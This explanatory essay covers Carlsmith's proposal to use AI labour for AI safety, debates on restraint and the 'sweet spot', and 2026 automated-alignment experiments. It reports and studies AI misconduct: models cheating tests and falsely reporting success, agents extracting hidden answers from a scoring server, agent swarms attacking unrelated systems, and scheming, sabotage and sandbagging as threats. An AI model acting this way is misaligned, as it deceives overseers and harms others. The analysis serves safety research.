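# Joe Carlsmith's "AI for AI safety": using AI to speed up safety research

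## What is "AI for AI safety", and why does Carlsmith argue for it?

"AI for AI safety" is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's name for strategies in which people use AI systems to help make later, more capable AI systems safe. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) argued that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour this way. The essay appeared on 14 March 2025 as the fourth in the series "How do we solve the alignment problem?"

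Carlsmith holds a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford. When the essay came out, he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he had led the team studying how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). AI companies have an obvious interest in the idea that AI can fix the dangers of AI, so it matters a little that he published the argument eight months before he joined one. Carlsmith has since written that he plans to accept Anthropic equity for now, and that the conflict of interest is real.

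### The frontier, the safety range and the security factors

Carlsmith defines the alignment problem as building highly capable AI systems that do not seek power against human wishes. Nobody knows how hard it is. The series' third essay separates the difficulty of the problem, which is a fact of nature, from the competence of the civilisation facing it, which people can change. For example, difficulty includes whether ordinary training tends to produce AI that deceives its overseers, while competence includes whether the overseers would notice. The overall chance of avoiding failure is then the average chance of coping with each possible version of the problem, weighted by how likely that version is to be the real one. A plan can therefore be worth a lot even if it would fail in the hardest cases, though Carlsmith is disturbed by how many plans seem to amount to dying if the problem turns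 out to be hard.

He explains what competence consists of with a toy model that has a single scale of AI capability. An actor's *capability frontier* is the most capable AI it has built so far. Its *safety range* extends up to the most capable AI it can handle safely. The actor is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range, and three capacities, the *security factors*, help keep it there. Safety progress extends the range. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is, which means knowing where the frontier and the edge of the range lie. Capability restraint is the ability to steer, slow or stop development when safety requires it.

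Carlsmith compares all this to an expedition into a dark cave with patches of toxic slime, which give off poison gas when touched. The explorers carry a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight for spotting it (risk evaluation), and they need the self-control to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime (capability restraint). If several expeditions are in the same cave, one careful team is not enough, because each team may hurry for fear that another will get ahead.

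AI for AI safety is the proposal to strengthen all three factors with AI labour. Carlsmith defines it as any strategy that relies centrally on future AI labour to make civilisation better at handling the alignment problem, and that does not assume humans must first make a radical advance on alignment themselves. The last condition makes the definition contentious, because almost everyone could accept the rest.

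The use he considers most important for safety progress is automated alignment research, in which AI systems come up with ideas for making AI safe, criticise them, run experiments and interpret the results. His next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is about this use. AI systems were already doing parts of this work in early 2025. They graded other models' outputs during training, labelled the neurons inside them and monitored their written reasoning for signs of cheating. AI could also help protect the outside world, for instance by securing so much of the world's software that a rogue system would struggle to copy itself out of its developer's computers, or by speeding up vaccine development and disease surveillance in case such a system tried to use a biological weapon.

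In risk evaluation, AI systems could design and run tests for dangerous abilities. They could also help write and check safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Carlsmith singles out forecasting, where events eventually show whether a prediction was right. Developers can use those outcomes to train an AI and measure how well it forecasts.

Capability restraint is perhaps the least obvious area for AI labour to help. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems could negotiate between rival developers or states, find deals that both sides prefer, and help design ways to verify compliance, such as monitoring mechanisms built into chips. The most extreme use is military enforcement, which he calls one of the scariest applications of AI for AI safety. In the third essay, he grants that if the main obstacle to a global pause is political will, and the technical means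 already exist, it is unclear how much AI labour would help.

### Two feedback loops

The case for urgency rests on a comparison between two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, developers use AI to do part of the research that makes AI more capable. Each new system is better at that research and takes on more of it, so AI's contribution can grow in both quantity and quality even if human researchers keep working at their usual pace. Carlsmith thinks the scariest scenarios are those in which this loop runs fast (an "intelligence explosion") and pushes frontier AI out of the safety range before anyone can respond.

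The safety loop starts with an AI system inside the safety range. People use it to improve the security factors, which widens the range. They can then safely use a more capable system, which does the same work better and widens the range again.

Carlsmith sees two ways for the safety loop to keep the capabilities loop safe. It can outpace the capabilities loop, expanding the safety range fast enough to keep the capability frontier within it. Or it can restrain the capabilities loop, by giving people good enough risk evaluation and strong enough controls on AI development to hold the frontier back when they need to.

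Some invented numbers illustrate why the balance between safety and capabilities work matters. Suppose AI speeds up capabilities work tenfold and safety work not at all. A year of capability progress then takes 52 ÷ 10 = 5.2 weeks, which leaves only 5.2 weeks for safety work. If AI also speeds up safety work fivefold, developers get 26 weeks' worth of safety work in that time. They could get the same 26 weeks without AI help on safety by limiting capabilities work to twice its old pace. If they did both, they would get 130 weeks' worth, or two and a half years, for each old year of capability progress. This calculation assumes that research scales neatly with labour, which is generous, since experiments also take computing power and time. It also doesn't settle whether a year of safety work is enough for a year of capability progress, and it may not be if the safety problem is hard.

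Carlsmith points out in a footnote that, in his model, when developers hold off on building more capable AI, safety researchers do not get better AI either, so the "feedback" in the safety loop stalls. They can still do a great deal of work with the systems they have. The value of a pause therefore depends partly on when it happens. Carlsmith raises the possibility of concentrating restraint on a "sweet spot" in which AI is already very useful for safety but cannot yet take over. However, he sees no decisive argument for doing so and is not sure that the capacity for restraint is limited in the first place.

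### Must humans make the breakthrough first?

Unlike the capabilities loop, the safety loop can't run on AI that is useful but unsafe, and some critics think this prevents it from ever starting.

Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, argued in 2024 that using each generation of AI to align the next puts the steps in the wrong order, because "we first need to achieve alignment to safely and effectively leverage AIs". They say the plan "never pays the cost of alignment" and assumes the problem will be solved somewhere along the way, with no explanation except that unaligned AIs will help.

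The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long been pessimistic about alignment, went further. As of January 2024, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky held that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They favoured a global pause on AI development, followed by an effort to make humans smarter, for example by "uploading" their minds to computers, so that they could then work out alignment.

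Enhanced humans are appealing partly because they would start out with human motives. Carlsmith doubts that this makes them as safe as it seems to. He argues that people are comfortable living among other people largely because no individual has the option of taking over, and he sees no reason in history to think that humans routinely turn down such an option when it is likely to work. An uploaded mind with the powers people fear in an AI might be dangerous for much the same reasons. He does not dismiss the route, though. AI labour could speed up the brain scanning and neuroscience it depends on, so enhanced humans could themselves be a product of AI for AI safety.

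Carlsmith's main reply to both groups is that anyone who wants to rely only on restraint, or only on human researchers, should have to make an especially strong case. He is fairly optimistic about automated alignment research, provided that people really try, and he worries that a sustained global pause will be very hard to get. Ruling out AI labour now would mean giving up in advance on "the most powerful tool in the toolbox", which he admits is also the most dangerous one. He thinks people may eventually have to give it up, but that the existing objections do not justify doing so, especially before anyone has made an extremely serious attempt. He also thinks restraint remains extremely important even if automated research works.

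This is a good reason not to abandon the idea early, but it does not answer the objection about ordering. If AI that is capable enough to help is also unsafe until someone solves alignment, then the serious attempt is itself the dangerous step, and the burden of proof starts to shift back towards the people who propose it. Carlsmith also concedes that the idea could do harm by giving companies an excuse to push ahead with dangerous development, or by drawing effort away from slowing it down. The MIRI route has a weakness too, because it needs a pause that lasts as long as human enhancement takes, which could be very long. So the disagreement is largely about forecasts of how useful AI can become before it is dangerous and how long governments and companies could hold a pause.

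### Neighbouring ideas

The proposal resembles d/acc, a programme that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out in 2023. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or democratic, and the programme aims to develop protective technologies faster than harmful ones. Buterin considered every kind of technology, and threats that included pandemics and authoritarian government as well as AI. Carlsmith considers only the use of AI labour on the alignment problem. This narrower scope allows the feedback loop, because safer AI helps to produce safer AI, whereas a better vaccine does not obviously help to produce the next one.

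Yudkowsky and MIRI use "pivotal act" to mean a single action, carried out by people using a powerful AI, that drastically improves the world's position on AI risk. Carlsmith also emphasises AI labour, but he distrusts the idea of one decisive action. He thinks the security factors could improve through a very large number of modest actions by many people and AI systems. The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a similar view of technical safety work in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), published two months before Carlsmith's essay. Barak expects safety to come from many overlapping layers of defence rather than from a brilliant idea that an "AI scientist" must discover. His view fits AI for AI safety well enough if the AI labour goes into building those layers, but it gives little support to the hope that an automated researcher will one day produce the solution.

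### Does the scheme describe the problem or the debate?

In one of the sharpest criticisms of the essay, a commenter observed that nearly all of Carlsmith's examples of AI helping with alignment are forms of "option control", which limits what an AI can do without changing what it wants. Carlsmith himself expects that option control will not be enough for superintelligent systems. The commenter slightly overstates the problem, since AI that grades outputs during training does help shape what the trained system wants. But the commenter is right that the concrete examples mostly cover the easier work, and that the essay offers least on understanding and designing an AI's motives, which is the work that matters most later on.

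John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the more basic complaint that the essay's categories seemed to describe well what people say about using AI for safety, but to be a poor guide to what will happen with real AI systems. Carlsmith conceded that the series was at risk of being "too anchored on the existing discourse" and asked where exactly it diverged from reality.

Wentworth thought that treating capability as one-dimensional was acceptable in a toy model, and that it made sense to separate knowing the risk from acting on it, but found the safety range more doubtful. The most capable AI that a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be very different from the most capable one that a real company, with its ordinary coordination failures, would manage to deploy safely. Different actors also have different frontiers and ranges, and survival depends on all of them.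 Wentworth also saw no clear reason to treat the frontier and the range as separate quantities, since they influence each other.

Carlsmith replied that the third essay had already named several of these complications, including the many actors and the gap between what a developer can do safely and what it will do. He had tried more elaborate schemes and preferred the simple one. He found it natural to picture risk rising with capability, and the ability to make AI safe having to keep up. That is a fair defence of a teaching device. Wentworth's point about real companies still matters, because the true safety range may be much shorter than the best available techniques would allow, and AI labour that improves the techniques will not by itself close that gap.

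Wentworth thought the essay was most out of touch with reality in its closing section, which lists "objections" to AI for AI safety instead of asking how the strategy might fail. Carlsmith agreed that failure modes are generally the better frame, but he considered this a point about wording and asked what the section had missed or got wrong. Wentworth's comments had not identified anything missing. The first three objections are that people may be unable to judge whether an AI's safety work is any good (evaluation failures), that power-seeking AIs may deliberately sabotage safety work in particular (differential sabotage), and that AIs capable enough to help may also be capable of taking over (dangerous rogue options). The other three are that the skills needed for safety work may arrive much later than those needed for capabilities research (uneven capability arrival), that too little time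 may remain once AI can help (inadequate time), and that the relevant institutions may not put enough resources into it (inadequate investment).

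## Is there a stage at which AI can help greatly but cannot take over?

The dangerous-options objection is that any AI capable enough to help with safety could also take over. It fails if there is a stage when AI is already very useful but still has no way to seize power.

Carlsmith calls this stage the "sweet spot" and defines it by two conditions. Frontier AI systems must be capable enough to radically improve the security factors, provided that people can get them to do the work. They must also be unable to disempower humanity, meaning that any attempt would have at most a trivial chance of success.

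The second condition concerns what the AI is able to do, regardless of its motives, and it depends partly on human efforts to close off the AI's routes to power. Carlsmith calls these efforts "countermeasures". They include monitoring the AI's work, limiting its access and making the outside world harder to attack. Better countermeasures keep more capable systems inside the sweet spot, and AI labour can help build them. The capability level at which the sweet spot starts can also vary by task. For example, AI may become good at helping rivals negotiate before it becomes good at alignment research, so the sweet spot for coordination would start earlier.

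Carlsmith sketches a strategy with five steps: reach the sweet spot or create it, stay there as long as possible, get the AI to do the safety work it is capable of, do a lot of that work, and hope that things are much better afterwards. He associates this approach with the AI safety researchers Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, though he is not sure they would accept his description. He expects all of it to be hard. Creating the sweet spot may take heavy investment in countermeasures, and staying there may take a lot of restraint. Staying is also frightening, because the AI is close to being able to take over and can probably speed up capabilities research if anyone lets it.

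### The spicy zone

Carlsmith doubts that countermeasures alone can contain superintelligent agents, because blocking superhuman strategies requires superhuman oversight. People don't have to build such agents, but if they do, they will probably have to leave the sweet spot at some point and enter what he calls the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. AI for AI safety can continue in that zone only if people have already learned enough about shaping an AI's motives, and they have to keep learning as AI becomes more capable.

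The danger in this zone is a matter of degree. A system with one difficult route to power that requires many copies to cooperate is less worrying than a system that could succeed alone in a dozen easy ways. With more routes available, the AI's scruples have to rule out more options, and better odds make an attempt worthwhile even for an AI that wants power only a little. Carlsmith thinks arguments about AI risk too often consider only the extreme case.

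If people use the sweet spot only to build better containment, they will reach the spicy zone without having solved the hardest part of the problem, which is the AI's motives.

### How long could the window last?

The length of the sweet spot depends on the range of capability it covers and how fast the frontier moves through that range. To illustrate with invented numbers, which are not Carlsmith's, suppose that AI becomes very useful for safety at a capability of 100 points and could take over at 130. If the frontier rises by 10 points a month, the sweet spot lasts 30 ÷ 10 = 3 months. At 20 points a month, it lasts 1.5 months. If countermeasures raise the upper limit to 150, it lasts 5 months at the slower pace and 2.5 months at the faster one. If the upper limit is at or below 100, there is no sweet spot, and slowing down will not create one.

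People who accept the dangerous-options objection think the real world resembles that last case. They reasonably argue that an AI that does alignment research well has to understand how developers train, test and monitor AI systems, and needs code and computing power to run its experiments. Much of that would also help it escape control. Carlsmith allows that the ability to take over could arrive before the ability to help, but he notes that the dangerous options may differ from one use to another. For instance, an AI that only makes forecasts needs far less access than one that trains other models.

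A second worry is that the window exists but developers will pass through it before they can do much with it, either because it is too narrow or because frontier AI capabilities advance too fast. People might also fail to notice that they are in the window.

Two 2026 reports by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, give some evidence on both worries. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They did not think Anthropic's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would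 detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

The reviewers' conclusion counts against the strongest form of the dangerous-options objection. By mid-2026 AI was doing a good deal of useful research work, and they still judged catastrophe unlikely. However, "useful" is a lower standard than Carlsmith's "radically improve", and AI may meet his standard only once it is much more dangerous.

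The reason for the low risk also matters, because safety that comes from an AI's limitations disappears as the AI improves, whereas good countermeasures might hold for longer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice as very unlikely. But if such misalignment did exist, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that catastrophic harm would be mitigated. Much of the company's case therefore depends on the models not having bad motives, while the sweet spot is supposed to be safe even if they do.

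For the second report, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many benchmark scores, they estimated the rate at 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure drops to 1.4 when they include models from all developers. AP (2026) reported more loosely that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and messier work may not have sped up as much.

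Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reported that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

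In the invented example, a pace 1.9 times as fast would cut the three-month window to about seven weeks. METR's figures don't show how wide the real window is, but they give more reason to worry that it will be brief. They also suggest that a developer could gain a fair amount of time by keeping its best AI out of capabilities research while still using it for safety. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, removing its help would slow the frontier's rise from 20 points a month to 12 and lengthen the window from 1.5 months to 2.5. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the contributions simply add up and that no competitor gets there first.

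The worry about failing to notice the window also has some support. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A company that recognises months late that it has crossed such a threshold could use up a short window before it decides to slow down.

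### When should developers slow down?

Carlsmith's case for concentrating restraint on the sweet spot assumes that people can hold back AI development for only a limited total time. Each month of delay during the sweet spot gives them another month of safety work with AI's help. If they use up the time earlier, AI cannot yet help much, and if they wait until AI could take over, they have to work with systems that are already dangerous.

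Carlsmith gives the counter-argument in the same essay. Early restraint may make later restraint easier instead of using up the capacity for it. Early efforts give governments and companies practice in cooperating, begin building the infrastructure, and make people willing to consider policies they previously would not have. A developer that races to the edge and promises to brake at the last moment also builds up momentum, and Carlsmith thinks people are right to doubt that it will brake in time.

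A short window strengthens this counter-argument. Rivals are unlikely to negotiate a deal and set up inspections within seven weeks, so they would have to prepare well before they needed to stop. This supports preparing early more than pausing early. Carlsmith took a similar position, which he called "building the brakes", in the tenth essay of his series in March 2026. He wrote it in a personal capacity, not on behalf of Anthropic.

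In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reached a conclusion about timing that resembles the sweet-spot argument. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models offer a great deal of insight, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Here he values the models mostly because researchers can study them, while Carlsmith's main reason is that they can do safety research. Both reasons favour slowing down once the models are good enough.

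Amodei said the matter was urgent because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. That would still not disempower humanity, but if he is right, the extra year or two has to come from a deliberate slowdown.

### Who can hold back, and for how long?

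In the March essay, Carlsmith separates restraint by a single developer from restraint that several developers or states agree on or have imposed on them. A developer acting alone can "burn a lead", which means slowing down for safety work until its competitors catch up. It can also drop out of the race and keep publishing safety research. Burning a lead needs nobody else's consent, but the time it provides is limited by the size of the lead, which is small in a close race. Dropping out does nothing to stop the developers who carry on.

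Collective restraint could provide more time. Carlsmith is relatively hopeful about domestic regulation. He thinks it reasonable to forbid a company from going ahead until a neutral third party certifies its safety case, under standards at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. International restraint is harder, but he thinks people often overstate the difficulty by treating it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does.

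Carlsmith illustrates this with two countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, the risk of extinction is 50%. If the other does, it is 60%. If neither races, it is 10%. When you expect the other country to race, racing cuts the risk from 60% to 50%. When you expect it to hold back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so you have a strong reason to hold back too. Both racing and holding back can therefore be stable, and a country that says its rival is bound to race may help cause the race. He adds that the argument can fail if one side does not believe in the danger.

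So far, companies have offered much less restraint than this. Amodei's September plan had three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and then an attempt at global coordination. Anthropic committed to the first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable but proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves AI. Under his proposal, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

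Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment and finds it hopelessly inadequate. The commitment does fit AI for AI safety, because it bars the new model only from capabilities research, so the company can use it for safety work immediately. Michael Parekh (2026) reported in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

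The waiting periods delay superintelligence only briefly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait before each new AI model is put to use delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants.

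A longer solo pause would require a longer lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a LessWrong critique, CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic's conduct shows that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, use its lead for alignment research, and then finish the intelligence explosion and gamble on a pivotal act. CA23 grants that this is one of very few fully worked-out plans, but expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. Amodei denies that the company's approach means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Even if he is right about the intention, a lead that short would limit what Anthropic could do alone. In the invented example, it would add less than a month to a window of 1.5 months.

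Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international deal. He also doubts that AI-accelerated safety research will make anyone confident about aligning superintelligence within a year or two. This directly contradicts the optimism behind AI for AI safety. If Lifland is right, a sweet spot of a few months would be far too short, even if it were used well.

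### Does the idea itself make restraint harder?

Carlsmith worries that work on AI for AI safety could speed up capabilities and distract people from restraint. But in the March essay he rejects the view that the safety community should abandon nearly all technical work and campaign for restraint instead. Even if AI does most of the alignment research, it needs time to do it, and that time is more useful if someone is doing the research. He thinks this argument holds even for people who expect alignment to be difficult. It does complicate the design of a pause, because a ban on nearly all AI development could also stop the alignment research the pause was meant to allow time for.

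The other worry is that a company can justify building each more dangerous system by saying it needs the system for safety research, and can always say the time to stop is one model away. This excuse is hard to expose when the company judges where the sweet spot ends. Outside evaluators with real access would help, because they could at least report that a threshold had been passed. But Amodei's stated condition for stopping altogether is that Anthropic comes to believe AI cannot be built safely, which leaves the decision to the company with the most to lose by stopping.

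## Can people get safety research from AI that they can trust?

Time in the sweet spot is worth little unless AI does good safety research during it and people can tell that it is good. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the sequel to "AI for AI safety", Carlsmith argued that people have "a real shot" at this but could quite plausibly fail.

### Why aim for an "alignment MVP"?

Carlsmith's target is an "alignment MVP", meaning AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. MVP stands for "minimum viable product", a business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. The phrase "alignment MVP" comes from Jan Leike, who wrote about it in 2022 while working on alignment at OpenAI.

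Carlsmith now thinks he was asking the wrong question when he asked how hard it would be for humans alone to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence would count as an "alignment MVP", an AI that can safely do alignment research, and some weaker systems probably would too. So building an MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If humans could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build an MVP and let it help with the rest. They might manage the MVP even if they couldn't do the whole job alone. People already assume something similar about capabilities, since they expect AIs rather than human researchers to take the last steps to superintelligence.

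This argument shows only that the MVP is no harder to build. If nearly all the difficulty lies in getting expert-level research out of an AI safely, building the MVP first saves little work. Carlsmith doubts that nearly all the difficulty lies there, because he expects superintelligence to bring problems of its own. He also accepts that expert-level research may not be enough, no matter how much is done. In that case, automated research could still help by producing evidence that superintelligence is too dangerous to build.

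Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of taking control from humans could also do expert-level alignment research, so somebody will probably have a suitable system before it is too late. The harder part is elicitation, which means getting the AI to do the work.

### Bad research with and without bad intent

Carlsmith spends much of the essay on failures that don't involve scheming by the AI. In reward hacking, the AI gets a good score by cheating, for instance by bypassing the tests its code is supposed to pass. In sycophancy, it caters to the views of whoever is judging it. Sometimes the judges can't tell what to think of a result, which Carlsmith calls cluelessness.

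Reward hacking is common in current models. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Part of the cause may be reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Ryan Greenblatt points out that this training discourages models from mentioning problems in their own work, because doing so lowers their reward.

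A scheming AI would do bad research on purpose, to improve its chances of gaining power later. It might plant errors (sabotage) or hold back good work it could have done (sandbagging). Commercial pressure protects less against scheming than against careless cheating. An AI that cheats carelessly will also cheat on tasks that companies want to sell, so they have a strong reason to fix it, whereas a schemer could do everything else well and fail only at safety research. Carlsmith sees three ways forward: the AI may turn out not to scheme, people may detect or prevent scheming, or they may get useful work even from a schemer by checking it thoroughly enough. Relying on the last of these scares him, and he would want it to be temporary.

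### Checking the output and checking the process

People can judge research by examining the research itself or the process that produced it. Carlsmith's example is a string theory textbook. A physicist can check the equations, while other readers may trust the book because they know professors wrote it.

Researchers who can recognise good alignment work by humans may still struggle to recognise it when it comes from AI. They usually have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to find the right answer and isn't gaming the review. They often lack that evidence about an AI, so they have to examine its output more strictly. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing human work is good, which makes "as good as top experts" an unclear standard.

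AI can help people check outputs through techniques known as scalable oversight, which include splitting a hard judgement into easier ones and having AI systems debate a claim in front of a human judge. Nobody knows how difficult the work can be before these techniques stop working. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could assess new research in string theory, however cleverly someone divided the task. An alignment MVP would be easier to oversee this way than a superintelligence, because the judges would only have to assess work at the level of top human experts.

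Researchers check the process by studying an AI's internal workings and its behavior on tasks where they can verify its answers. They use this evidence to try to predict how it will behave on tasks where they can't verify its answers. A scheming AI could make this evidence misleading by behaving well whenever it expected to be checked.

### Three kinds of research

Some research is much easier to check than other research. To check what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" work, people only need to see whether a score improved. A lot of capabilities research is like this, and so is some alignment research, such as reducing how often a model flatters its users.

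"Normal science" takes more judgement to evaluate, because people have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and whether an explanation fits the data. Even so, fields such as physics and biology have a strong record, because further experiments tend to expose mistakes. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research in this group and calls it empirical alignment research.

Carlsmith calls research "conceptual" when people can check the results only by thinking and arguing about them. Philosophy and futurism are typical examples. In alignment, conceptual work includes identifying new threats, clarifying what an agent is, and criticising plans that nobody can test yet. Humans have a much weaker record of agreeing on the answers to such questions than in other kinds of research. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith would not call it conceptual research, because physicists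 could test its predictions.

Carlsmith's plan is to automate empirical research first. People could then use very large numbers of AI researchers to test and improve the checking methods. For example, these researchers could find out which forms of debate lead judges to true conclusions, or what a model's internal workings reveal about its honesty. With better methods, people could start to trust AI with conceptual research too. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building the MVP won't require major conceptual advances that people can't check, although he assumes the full path to safe superintelligence will.

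The move from empirical to conceptual research looks like the weakest part of the plan. To find out whether debate leads people to the right answer in philosophy, researchers need to know the right answer, a difficulty Carlsmith acknowledges. Researchers can test debate on questions with known answers, but it is hard to check whether the results carry over to questions without them.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

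Two experiments from Anthropic's fellowship programme show how far the early part of this plan had got by 2026. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for humans supervising AI smarter than themselves. Leike, now at Anthropic, was one of the researchers.

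They measured success by the "performance gap recovered". A result of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a result of 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers. Suppose the weak teacher scores 60 on a test and a strong model trained on the correct answers scores 80. Recovering 0.23 of the gap then gives a score of 60 + 0.23 × 20 = 64.6, and recovering 0.97 gives 79.4.

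Those two fractions are the experiment's main results. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat data, and their best attempt recovered 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. The nine copies worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. They came up with their own ideas, ran experiments and shared what they found on a forum. Starting each one in a different direction, even a vague one, helped. Without that, they soon settled on similar ideas, but their result was still almost three times the human one, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

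The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the humans only tuned old methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test, which makes results on new material more informative. There, the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths problems and 0.47 on coding problems. Their second-best recovered 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse.

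The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this in its summary as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical post it had recovered 0.78, so the method behind the headline figure was apparently not tested this way. Wen and colleagues suspect that the result was due to how they set up the trial. They also found that the agents tended to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they worked with.

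The agents gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On the coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some trained many versions of a model from different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others extracted hidden answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. Limiting submissions prevented these hacks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours.

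### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used a setup that was harder to game. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known failures, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, used each one to train a small open model for about half an hour, and checked how the model scored.

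The score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if a method failed to improve on any one of them. The evaluator rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and the researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all the tests where an AI auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversation.

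For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

The comparison was not fair, as Chen and colleagues say. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from each result. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. The experiment does show that agents can search through many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour the human researchers received. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

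A smaller trial came closer to Carlsmith's safety feedback loop, in which today's AI helps make its successor safe. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, which covers only the ten failures, so the gap between the two models may be wider in other respects.

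### Which of Carlsmith's categories did the agents manage?

Both experiments mostly tested number-go-up research. Humans chose the problem and how to score it, and the agents raised the score. The agents did form hypotheses and design experiments, and the checks on new data and larger models belong to normal science. But nobody asked the agents to decide what was worth measuring, or what their results implied about the safety of a deployed system. The experiments did not test conceptual research, or whether the safeguards would hold against a schemer. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

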